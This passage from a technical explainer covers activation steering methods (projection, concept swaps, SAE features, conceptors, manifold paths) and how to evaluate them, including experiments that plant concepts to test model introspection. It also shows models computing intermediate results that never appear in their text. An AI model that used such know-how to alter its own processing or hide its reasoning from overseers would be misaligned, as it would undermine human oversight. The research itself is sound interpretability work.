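If concept vectors overlap, projection can still remove too much. Suppose the vector for "dog" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation consists of 1.7 units of cat, 0.5 units of dog and something unrelated:

1.7 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 5) = (2, 0.4, 5)

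The dot product with the cat vector is 2 rather than 1.7 because the dog vector contributes 0.3. Projection subtracts all 2 units of the cat vector, which leaves half a unit of dog and −0.3 units of cat. Subtracting 1.7 units instead gives (0.3, 0.4, 5), which contains the original half unit of dog and no cat.

The better choice depends on how later layers use the concept. Projection stops cats from affecting a neuron whose input weights point along the cat vector. Subtracting 1.7 units does the same for a neuron that dogs don't affect because its input weights are perpendicular to the dog vector.

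### Setting a feature to a chosen value

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates the strength f of each of its features, so a researcher can move a feature to any target value f*. If d is the feature's direction, the change is

h′ = h + (f* − f)d

In the earlier example of an SAE with three features, the feature with direction (1, 0) had a strength of 2.5 for the activation (3, 1). Setting this feature to 5 changes the activation to (5.5, 1), and setting it to 0 changes it to (0.5, 1). A researcher could instead rebuild the activation from the edited list of features, but with the feature set to 5, that would give (5, 0.5). This result lacks the (0.5, 0.5) that the SAE failed to reconstruct, which the formula above keeps.

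Templeton and colleagues used this method on the Golden Gate Bridge feature of Claude 3 Sonnet. When they set the feature to ten times its highest observed value, the model described itself as the bridge. However, even simple baselines steered models better than SAE features in Wu, Arora and colleagues' *AXBENCH* (2025). One difficulty is that a feature can respond to a concept without influencing the output much. Researchers at Anthropic found that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether it will steer behaviour.

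### Swapping two concepts

A swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts and leaves the rest of the activation alone. It starts by writing the two concept vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix V. The *pseudoinverse* of V, written V†, then gives the coordinates c, the amounts of the two vectors whose sum comes closest to the activation:

c = V†h

The last step exchanges the two coordinates and adds the difference to the activation:

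h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

For the activation (2, 0.4, 5), the coordinates are 1.7 for cat and 0.5 for dog. After the exchange, the activation has 0.5 units of cat and 1.7 of dog:

0.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.7 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 5) = (1.52, 1.36, 5)

The third number stays at 5 because both concept vectors have a zero in that position. The pseudoinverse accounts for overlap between the vectors, which projection handles badly.

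*Verbalizable Representations* swapped J-lens vectors to test whether Claude models reason with concepts they don't mention. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer, the model has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector at every token position changed the top answer from 8 to 6.

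A swap can also change a plan. Given a first line ending in "night", Sonnet 4.5 normally ended the second line with "the coming fight". The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line. Swapping it for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it. In another test, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese. Its middle layers contained the English words "big" and "bigger", and swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to the word for "long".

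The researchers then tried 50 factual questions that each needed one unstated intermediate step. They replaced the intermediate concept with a random one of the same kind and checked whether the answer that matched the new concept ranked first. It did in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "spider" vector might already contain the answer "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly, without changing any reasoning about animals. To check this, the researchers also swapped the vectors for the answers and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, typically by about 17% of the model's depth, which is expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

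### One swap, many questions

If a vector stands for a concept in general, the same swap should work whatever the question is. For example, replacing France with China should change the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. The researchers tested this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four kinds of question for each and twelve swaps per question. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of the 192 trials.

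Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present, as measured by the cosine between its J-lens vector and the activation. This is partly because a swap changes each concept's coordinate by the difference between the two. If the original concept's coordinate is 1.7 and the other's is 0.5, the swap lowers the first and raises the second by 1.2. If they are 0.6 and 0.5, each changes by only 0.1, so the activation stays nearly the same. Doubling the strength of the swap doubles the change, turning 1.7 and 0.5 into −0.7 and 2.9. At double strength, the number of successes rose from 76 to 101.

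A weak reading can also mean that the model stores the information in another direction, which the swap doesn't change. Swaps worked most reliably for countries, which had the strongest readings, and poorly for number words, which had the weakest. The model may calculate with small numbers without using the J-space, or its vectors for small numbers may not line up with the J-lens vectors for number words.

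Even a successful swap can leave other copies of the information intact. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answers to several questions. For a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and for the currency before the euro, the franc instead of the peseta. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence that the researchers inserted. The pattern was similar across eight passages, so a researcher who tests only one kind of question can easily overestimate how thoroughly a swap has replaced a concept.

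Swaps also work better inside the J-space than outside it. For 90 questions with an unstated step, the researchers built a vector for each intermediate concept from average activations and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space parts changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainders, which held 85–90% of the variance, did so in 28%. This second rate fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space coordinates at their original values, so later layers seem to have used the changed remainder to write the new concept into the J-space. Removing a concept can therefore require repeating the operation at several layers.

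### Acting on several directions at once

A single vector captures only part of a concept that occupies several directions. A *conceptor* is a matrix that keeps some directions of an activation and weakens others. Herbert Jaeger developed conceptors for recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. Postmus and Abreu (2024) applied them to language models in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*.

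To build a conceptor, a researcher records activations x from texts that express the concept and averages the products xxᵀ into a matrix R. The conceptor is

C = R(R + I/a²)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and the *aperture* a determines how much the conceptor lets through. Each principal direction of R has an energy r, the average squared size of the recorded activations in that direction. Along it, the conceptor multiplies an activation by

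gain = r / (r + 1/a²)

Suppose three directions have energies of 9, 1 and 0.01. With an aperture of 1, their gains are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01, so the activation (2, 2, 2) becomes (1.8, 1, 0.02). With an aperture of 10, the gains are 0.999, 0.99 and 0.5, so the same activation shrinks much less.

A researcher can replace the activation with βCh, where β is the strength, or mix the old and new versions:

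h′ = (1 − β)h + βCh

In the example with an aperture of 1, β = 0.5 gives (1.9, 1.5, 1.01).

In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a sentiment conceptor from 100 pairs of positive and negative sentences. They tested it on 500 new prompts and counted how often a classifier scored the steered text higher than the normal output. In Gemma-2-2B, the steered text scored higher for 68% of prompts with the conceptor and 56% with each of the two methods that add a vector. In Gemma-2-9B, it scored higher for 72% with the conceptor and at most 61% with vector addition. For the other two concepts they tested, the conceptor's lead was only 2 to 9 percentage points.

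Conceptors also led to degenerate output less often than adding a vector did, when the researchers mixed the old and new activations. They called a setting degenerate if it more than doubled the average length of the output, usually because the text became repetitive. With conceptors, this happened in 13% of settings when they mixed the activations and 38% when they replaced the activation entirely, compared with 30% for adding a difference of means and 58% for adding a plain average.

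The sentiment conceptor can't simply replace a vector that makes text more cheerful, though. It is computed from positive and negative sentences pooled together, and its gains are never negative, so it can't turn a negative component of the activation into a positive one. The difference of means it was compared with wasn't built to point towards positive text either, because it contrasted sentences that had sentiment with neutral ones. A conceptor can also keep much more than its concept. With an aperture of 10, the gains of the sentiment conceptor in Gemma-2-2B added up to about 196, and its 200 example sentences can span at most 200 directions. It therefore kept almost everything in those sentences, including their topics.

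### Moving along a curve

When values lie on a curve, as the days of the week do, moving an activation in a straight line from one value to another can take it through activations that the model never produces on its own. On a circle with radius 1, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Friday is at (−0.90, −0.43). The point halfway between them is (−0.14, 0.17), only 0.22 from the centre. Each day's position has a dot product of 1 with itself and at most 0.62 with any other day's. The halfway point's highest dot product is 0.20, with both Wednesday and Thursday, so later layers get a weak signal that doesn't match any day.

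In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) instead moved activations along the curve. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and recorded activations at layer 28 of 32. They used principal component analysis to reduce each activation to 64 numbers, averaged the activations for questions with the same answer, and drew a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the averages.

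They compared two paths from a starting activation h₀ to an end h₁:

straight line: (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

curve: s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

Both paths start at t = 0 and end at t = 1. The numbers u₀ and u₁ are positions along the curve, and the function s turns a position into an activation. If Tuesday is at position 1 and Friday at position 4, the halfway point is 2.5, between Wednesday and Thursday. At each of 50 points on each path, the researchers replaced the model's activation with the one at that point and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers.

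Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order, while along the straight line the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* reports that the straight line also raised the probability of words that aren't days at all. The toy circle predicts a weak signal in the middle but not the jumps. The jumps probably occur because each day's average also has parts that the other days lack, so a straight line from Tuesday to Friday contains none of the parts unique to Wednesday.

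To measure the difference, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted another curve to the probabilities that the model produces without any intervention. They compared each steered output p with the closest output q on that curve:

distance = −ln(sum of √(pᵢqᵢ))

The distance is zero if p and q are identical. If p is 0.5 for Tuesday and 0.5 for Friday, and q is 0.8 for Tuesday and 0.1 each for Monday and Wednesday, the distance is −ln √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.46. The table shows the distance accumulated over a whole path, averaged over many pairs of values.

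| Task | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, moving activations along the straight line took the model's outputs 2.8 times as far from its natural outputs as moving them along the fitted curve. The researchers also searched for activations that would make the probabilities follow the natural curve. The activations they found for weekdays were much closer to the fitted curve than to the straight line.

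Two-dimensional surfaces work in a similar way. In one test, each square of a five-by-five grid was assigned an arbitrary word, and the prompt listed the words along a random walk through the grid. The model learned the layout from the prompt alone. The researchers fitted a surface to the activations, and moving along one of its coordinates changed the horizontal position in the grid but not the vertical position.

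Both paths end at the same activation, so the curve has no advantage for only changing Tuesday to Friday. It helps with values in between, or when the goal is to move every day forward by the same number of steps. The close match between activations and outputs is less surprising at layer 28 of 32, because little computation remains. In all the language tasks, the answer was a value on the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge this and say it is still unclear whether the method works for abstract traits, whole passages of text, or intermediate steps in a calculation.

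A published critique, *Single Token Geometry 04*, objects that the study never precisely defines a manifold in a neural network. It points out that the curves are fitted to recorded activations and outputs, not to the computation that produces them. It adds that the study doesn't explain why distances along the two curves match so well. These are fair limits on the theory, but they don't weaken the comparison in the table, which needs only a curve through typical activations. The critique's own explanation comes from a rival theory that its author promotes, and it offers no experiment to decide between the two theories.

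### Steering with a neuron's output

A researcher can also steer with a neuron's output vector, without collecting texts or training anything. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that depends on context, because the model adds the vector only when the neuron fires. They chose neurons using the passages that activate each one, automated descriptions, and J-lens readings of the neurons' outputs. Steering with the output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

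One way to use a neuron is to add its output vector w at every position, like any other concept vector. The other is to multiply the neuron's activation, so that the amount of w added at each position depends on how active the neuron already is there. If a neuron for Colorado has an activation of 2 at the word "Denver" and 0 elsewhere, tripling its activation adds 4w at "Denver" and nothing at other positions.

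The *Neuron Persona Library* applied the first method to every MLP neuron in Qwen3-8B, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" The formula was

h′ = h ± k × r × w/|w|

where r is the typical length of an activation at that layer. The strength k began at 1.25 and dropped to 1, 0.75 or 0.5 if the answer was incoherent. The model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or about 4%.

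These pushes are very strong. At k = 1.25, the added vector is longer than the activation, and if the two are perpendicular, the result has a cosine of only 0.62 with the original. So we can't infer from the replies what a neuron does at its normal strength. Under strong pushes, processing the questions in different batches was enough to change about a third of the replies. Clear identities were more stable, with 536 of 580 reappearing in all three batch arrangements tried.

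### Changing several concepts together

Concepts that overlap get in each other's way when a researcher changes them one after another. Projecting "cat" out of the activation (2, 0.4, 5) gives (0, 0.4, 5). Projecting "dog" out of the result gives (−0.19, 0.14, 5), which again has a component along the cat vector. The method used for swaps avoids this by handling both vectors together:

h′ = h + V(c* − V†h)

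Here c* lists the desired amount of each concept. Setting both amounts to zero gives (0, 0, 5). The same formula works for more than two concepts. But if their vectors are nearly parallel, a small error in the activation can cause a large error in the coordinates.

Adding several vectors can make the activations too long. The sum of three vectors of length 1 has length 1.7 if they are perpendicular, but 2.8 if their cosines with one another are 0.8. Deng's vectors for empathy, accountability and minimalism have cosines of about 0.8. Adding all three at twelve consecutive layers made the activations up to 3.4 times their normal length, and the probability of the most likely next word fell from 43% to 11%.

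Deng's remedy has three parts. It makes the vectors perpendicular by subtracting from each one its projections onto the vectors before it. It rescales the result so that the total length stays the same. And it changes only the output of the attention blocks instead of the whole residual stream. Deng tested the remedy on 50 school maths problems while adding the same three concepts:

| Method | Problems solved |
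|---|---|
| No change to the model | 46 |
| All three parts of the remedy | 49 |
| Without making the vectors perpendicular | 46 |
| Applied to the whole layer's output | 2 |
| Plain addition | 2 |

With so few problems, the difference between 46 and 49 could be chance. The two failures are clear. Deng says that changing the whole layer's output failed because it damaged the facts that the MLP blocks supply. A simpler explanation is that an attention block's output is only one of many vectors that add up to the stream, so the same relative change to it affects the stream much less.

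Making the vectors perpendicular didn't affect the maths, but it kept the concepts distinct. Without it, the strongest concept dominated the model's writing. However, the later vectors no longer represent quite the same concepts. If three vectors have pairwise cosines of 0.8, the third has a cosine of only 0.54 with its original version after the subtraction. This is harmless if the shared part comes from how the vectors were made, such as from a common baseline prompt. If the shared part belongs to the meaning of the concepts, which concept keeps it depends on the order of the vectors.

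Conceptors offer another way to combine concepts, using operations that resemble logic:

NOT A = I − A

A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

A AND B keeps only what both conceptors keep. If A has a gain of 0.9 in some direction and B has a gain of 0.5, A AND B has a gain of 0.47. If B's gain is 0.01 instead, the combined gain is also about 0.01.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tried this in Gemma-2-2B on 300 multiple-choice questions, where the answers expressed sentiment, a political leaning, both or neither. The combination "sentiment AND NOT politics" raised the probability of the answer that expressed only sentiment from 0.27 to 0.33, while the sentiment conceptor by itself raised it only to 0.28. "Sentiment AND politics" raised the probability of the answer that expressed both from 0.26 to 0.32, but the model didn't choose that answer more often. The researchers attribute this to the small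 overlap between the two concepts, and expected AND to work better for related ones. But for two social issues with more than twice as much overlap, the probability rose by a similar amount, from 0.29 to 0.34.

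## Testing whether a change did what was intended

Suppose a researcher adds a vector for politeness and the model's answers become more polite. The vector may have changed the concept as intended, or it may have disrupted the model so badly that it produces short stock phrases that happen to sound polite. To tell the difference, researchers can add vectors that point in other directions, vary the vector's strength, test unrelated abilities, and compare the answers with those the model gives when asked to be polite.

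### Pushing in other directions

Adding to the activations a random vector as long as the politeness vector shows the effect of disturbance alone. If the answers become as polite as they do with the politeness vector, that vector's direction doesn't matter. The lengths must match, because a shorter random vector would disturb the model less and make the politeness vector's effect look more dependent on its direction than it is.

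The vector for an unrelated concept, made the same way and scaled to the same length, is a stricter control than a random vector. Concept vectors made by the same method often share a large component, whereas a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given concept vector. If the vector for "bread" makes answers more polite, as the politeness vector does, the effect probably comes from how the vectors were made.

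Another quick check is to subtract the vector instead of adding it. Subtracting a politeness vector should make the answers ruder. If they become more polite either way, the effect comes from disturbing the activations in general.

### Varying the strength

Testing only one strength can make a good vector look useless. For *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) produced 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and up to 45 strengths. They used GPT-5-nano to sort the answers into those that lacked the concept, those that expressed it and still answered the prompt, and those that no longer answered coherently. For the concept "contains emojis" and the prompt "What is machine learning?", the three kinds of answer would be a plain definition, a definition with a few emojis, and a long string of emojis.

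As the strength increased, fewer answers lacked the concept and more were incoherent, so the success rate rose and then fell. Overall, only 11–23% of answers succeeded, depending on the model and method, but this includes answers at strengths that were too weak or too strong. For some concepts, only a narrow range of strengths separated no effect from incoherence. On two of the models, vectors from linear probes needed about 20 times the strength of difference-of-means vectors, so comparing the two methods at the same strength would not be very informative.

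Surface features such as emojis and capitals had lower success rates (7–15%) than habits such as asking a clarifying question (13–30%). This is surprising because Makwana's J-lens vectors worked well for capitals but poorly for complex behaviours. How a vector is made may affect its success as much as the kind of concept it represents.

Fan and colleagues excluded cases where the unsteered answer already expressed the concept. Otherwise, a summary of an academic paper would count as a success for "formal tone" even if steering had no effect. Researchers should also choose which steering strength to report using one set of prompts and measure its effect on another, because if they try enough strengths, one will do well by chance.

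### Looking for damage

A steered model can express the concept perfectly and still lose other abilities. When Deng used plain addition to add three concepts, the model solved only 2 of 50 maths problems, down from 46. Testing the model on unrelated tasks reveals such failures, which a test of the concept alone would miss.

Some common scoring methods hide the damage steering does to a model. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured how strongly SAE features increase refusals. At one layer, they discarded about 24% of the outputs as broken before calculating the refusal rate. This keeps gibberish from counting as refusal, but the resulting rate doesn't measure how often steering broke the model. Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage because they only compare the model's scores for the given answers, so a model could pass one and still be unable to write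 a coherent paragraph.

### Comparing steering with a prompt

Steering should be compared with a good prompt, since anyone who wants a more polite model could ask it to be polite. This comparison matters less when the aim is to find out which concepts a model uses internally, because a prompt can't change one activation and leave the rest unchanged.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, makes this comparison for 500 concepts taken from the labels of SAE features. It steers Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at two fixed layers in each model. Methods that need training data get 144 texts per concept, half of which contain the concept. The steered model answers ten instructions at each of 14 steering strengths. Half of the instructions are used to choose the best strength, and the other half to compute the score.

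A language model acts as judge and gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for following the instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 on the three criteria give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any criterion makes the overall score zero, so a model gets no credit for fluently praising the Golden Gate Bridge when the user asked for a recipe.

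AxBench also tests how well each method detects concepts, including on passages that use a related word in a different sense. It measures this with AUROC, the probability that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the models and layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
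| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edit of the activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (trained add-on to the weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
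| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

An answer without a zero scores at least 1. The difference of means averaged 0.239, so at least 76% of its answers scored zero on at least one of the three criteria. Prompting also improved more than steering did with the larger model, rising from about 0.71 in Gemma-2-2B to about 1.07 in Gemma-2-9B.

### What later work changed

The low scores for SAEs came partly from poor labels. If a feature labelled "baseball" stands for sports statistics, steering with it won't produce text about baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features in Gemma-2-9B by matching them with the tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange forums. They kept the best matches and tested them on AxBench's instructions. For several forums, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though not as well as prompting.

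This shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that a typical one does. The new concepts were also easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen also found errors by the judge, including zero scores for concept match on answers that clearly matched the concept. They still describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than in products.

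AxBench's use of fixed layers may also have lowered steering's scores. Robertson and colleagues argue that steering often scores low at a fixed layer because nobody found the right settings, even though a good vector exists. When they searched over all layers and nine strengths, steering worked at many settings for some concepts and only within a narrow range for others. This is a fair objection to concluding that a concept can't be steered, but prompting still has the practical advantage of needing no such search.

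### Why a good detector can steer badly

In AxBench, linear probes detected concepts almost as well as any method but were among the worst at steering. This is because a probe gives a lot of weight to numbers that rarely vary, since even a small change in them is informative.

Suppose a concept raises the first number in an activation by 2 and the second by 0.1. For unrelated reasons, the two numbers also vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. Each difference is one standard deviation, so both numbers are equally informative about the concept. The best probe's weights are the differences divided by the variances, which gives (2/4, 0.1/0.01) = (0.5, 10).

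Adding four times this vector raises the first number by 2, as the concept does. But it also raises the second number by 40, which is 400 times its standard deviation, and later layers have never processed such an activation. Adding the difference of means, (2, 0.1), raises both numbers by the same amounts as the concept does, but it is the worse detector of the two because noise in the first number dominates its readings.

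The two SAE rows in the table show a similar gap. Choosing features by how well they detected the concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. The difference of means avoids the probe's problem but steered far worse than ReFT-r1, so such a vector can still contain a lot that doesn't help with steering.

### Inside and outside the J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested which part of a concept vector affects what a model reports. As described earlier, the researchers split the "Tell me about" vectors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 into a part inside the J-space, which held a median of 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then told the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. If it was about to answer "soccer", for example, they could swap soccer for rugby using only one part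 of each vector. They scaled all the changes to the same size so that the remainder would not have a larger effect just because it was larger.

When the researchers swapped the J-space parts, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders. Swapping pure J-lens vectors succeeded in 88%. The researchers then repeated the remainder swaps while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values in every layer. Success fell from 5% to zero, so the remainders had affected the answers only through the J-space.

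This may help explain why adding a whole concept vector is inefficient. If a vector has length 1 and 6.5% of its squared length lies in the J-space, the part in the J-space has length 0.25 and the rest has length 0.97. Adding the vector therefore moves the activations almost four times as far along the rest as along the J-space part. Movement along the rest hardly changes the word the model names, but it may still disturb other processing.

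The test is somewhat biased towards the J-space, because J-lens vectors are defined by their effect on the words a model produces. The remainder may matter more for other behaviour, such as continuing a passage in Spanish, which the model still did after the earlier swap to "French". A vector could therefore affect how a model writes even if it doesn't change what the model names.

### Predicting success before steering

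Because testing every layer and strength is expensive, several studies have looked for signs in the activations that steering will work. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, used an index called d′. They project the training activations onto the difference-of-means vector and compare the gap between the two groups with the spread within them:

d′ = |mean with the concept − mean without it| / √(average of the two variances)

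In the first example of a difference of means, the texts with the concept scored 8 and 14, and those without it scored 2 and 0. The means are 11 and 1, and the variances are 9 and 1, which average 5, so d′ = (11 − 1)/√5 ≈ 4.5. Unlike the signal-to-noise ratio of Bhattarai and Alhanai, d′ leaves out variation in directions perpendicular to the vector.

Hundia and colleagues tested five behaviours, including flattery and short-sightedness, on multiple-choice questions in three models. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths took 110 runs. Using only the layer with the highest d′ took five runs and achieved a median of 83% of the best possible improvement. Trying the top three layers took 15 runs and raised the median to 97%. When the models wrote free text, the top three layers achieved medians of 90–100%, depending on which tokens the researchers used to build the vector.

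Some failures don't show up in these medians. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, steering at the layer with the highest d′ raised the score from 0.36 to 0.48, while steering at another layer raised it to 0.80. The researchers also tried to predict whether steering would work on an individual prompt from the position of its activation along the vector. These predictions worked for multiple-choice questions when d′ was high, but were unreliable for free text.

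Fan and colleagues did better with individual answers by using more information. Their classifier compares steered and unsteered activations at several layers over the first six tokens and predicts whether the answer will lack the concept, succeed or become incoherent. For concepts it hadn't seen in training, its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, averaged about 0.7 out of 1 over the three outcomes. This is good enough to stop many failing attempts early, but not to replace checking the finished text.

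Khan and colleagues measured the smallest strength at which each SAE feature raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features with many close neighbours, meaning other features with similar directions, tended to need less strength. The rank correlation was −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, but only about −0.2 to −0.3 in Llama-3.1-8B, and it weakened in the deepest layers of the Gemma models. The neighbours could be used to rank features roughly by the strength they needed, but not to predict the actual strength.

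Khan and colleagues think some features are easier to steer with because pushing along them also pushes along neighbouring features, which may increase refusals too. If so, the easiest features to steer with would also be the least specific. The study didn't measure side effects, so it can't show whether they are.

A feature's connections to later features can also suggest which effects to test for. Anthropic researchers found that one of the two similar "green" features mentioned earlier connected mainly to features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. Suppressing it didn't change the model's answer about the colour of grass, but it made the model give the code for blue instead of the code for green. A feature can therefore seem to have no effect only because the researcher tested it with the wrong question.

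The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.7 pick out the effective feature from groups of three to five similar-looking features. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only texts that activate each feature. Also showing it the downstream connections improved the score to 0.381, and adding the words each feature promotes improved it to 0.355. The improvement is modest, and the test had only ten groups.

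### Asking the model whether a thought was planted

Another way to test a vector is to ask the model whether it detects the change, as in the earlier experiment with "lightning". Lindsey introduced this test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The text contains no clue, so the model has to use its activations to tell whether someone has added a concept and which one. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, with almost no false alarms.

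A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. The base version of Gemma3-27B, which has had no training as an assistant, reported noticing a thought in about 40% of trials with a planted concept and 42% of trials without one, so its reports didn't indicate whether a concept had been planted. The assistant version detected 39% of planted concepts with no false alarms. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, this ability first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, not after training on good answers alone.

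*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced Gemma's detection of planted vectors to two groups of features. "Gate" features make "no" the default answer. "Evidence carriers" each respond weakly to certain directions, and a planted vector activates many of them, which together suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the strongest gates to the values they have when no vector is planted, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

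The model's training to deny having thoughts also affects its answers. At a lower strength, the assistant version reported 10.8% of planted concepts. Removing the direction that makes the model refuse requests raised this to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Even when a model reports nothing, the vector may still have had a detectable effect inside it.

A "yes" can be misleading too, because steering may make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B at 40 combinations of layer and steering strength. Planting a concept increased the preference for "yes" at least as much on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, as on the question about thoughts. This model's apparent detection of planted concepts was therefore entirely a bias towards "yes".

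Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, avoided this problem by asking the model where the change was. They added a concept vector at one of ten token positions or at none, and the model had to give the position or answer "none". They read the answer from the scores for the first output token, so they didn't need a judge.

| Model | Correct position | False alarms |
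|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 12% |

Guessing would give the right position 10% of the time, and random vectors of the same length scored lower. The concepts tested had done well in an earlier round, so the results overstate performance on concepts in general. The wording also mattered a lot. When the positions were labeled with digits in shuffled order, Llama reported a change in 87% of trials where nothing had been changed.

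Zou and colleagues found that a small group of attention heads influenced whether the model reported a change, while one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* had found that MLPs mattered most and that no single attention head was essential. The two results are compatible, because to report a position the model must use attention to move information from that position to the answer.

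Detecting a change is also much easier than identifying it. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B detected 61% of planted concepts but only 9% of random vectors, so it wasn't responding only to the size of the change. But it named the right concept in only 3.3% of trials. When the researchers steered it without asking about its thoughts, it mentioned the concept in 8.7% of trials. Of the models that allowed this comparison, only Gemma-3-27B named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts than when steered without the question. Steering may therefore make a model name the right concept without the model observing itself.

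*Latent Introspection* (2026) addresses the same problem by planting the concept earlier in the conversation and switching the steering off before the model writes its answer. The vector then couldn't push the answer directly, though its traces in the stored activations could still affect it. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reported a planted concept in 0.3% of trials with the default prompt, and in 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how such introspection might work.

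Excluding incoherent answers can make detection rates hard to interpret. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) calculated its rates from coherent answers only and included strengths at which as few as 5% of answers were coherent. With 5% coherent, a detection rate of 50% could mean the model clearly reported a thought in just one of 40 trials.

The better-controlled tests show that some models' answers depend on changes to their activations that can't be detected from the text. They don't show that a model can accurately describe its ordinary thoughts or identify what a planted vector means. For some pairs of opposite vectors, Gemma reported a thought with either vector, which suggests that it can detect a disturbance without identifying its content. Whether a model reports a planted thought is therefore only weak evidence about whether the vector stands for the intended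 concept.

### What to ask of a steering claim

A reader can judge most steering claims by looking for these results:

- the effect of a random vector and of an unrelated concept's vector, both as long as the vector being tested
- how often the unsteered model already shows the behaviour
- results over a range of strengths, with the reported strength chosen on separate prompts
- the share of incoherent answers, including any that the researchers discarded, and performance on unrelated tasks
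- the same effect across several kinds of question, with control questions if the answer is "yes" or "no"
- a comparison with a well-written prompt, if the purpose is to change the model's behaviour

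## Computing with vectors in place of text

A language model can work out a partial result and use it without writing it down. But each time it produces a token, it reduces its final vector to a single word or part of a word. Some newer systems instead feed the vector back to the model, predict vectors for whole sentences, or pass vectors to a second model. How much they gain depends on how much ordinary models already work out without writing it down.

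### Silent steps in ordinary models

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49. They used the J-lens to follow the values 21, 42 and 49 through the layers. None appeared in the first third of the model. All three then rose in the rankings together, perhaps because the model was preparing to output a number. They separated at around 71% of the model's depth, with 21 reaching first place, 42 following about eight percentage points later, and 49 coming first only in the final layers. Swapping activations between runs confirmed that each value affected the answer at about the depth where the J-lens showed it.

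Models can also calculate while writing about something else. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The copied sentence gave no sign of the calculation, but the J-lens showed "nine" and then "seven" in the middle of the word "crookedly".

The number of layers limits how many steps such a calculation can have, because each step needs the result of the one before. Writing the steps down removes this limit, since every new token starts again at the first layer and can use what the model has already written. This is one reason *chain of thought*, in which a model writes out its reasoning before the answer, helps with hard problems.

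### Tasks that need the J-space

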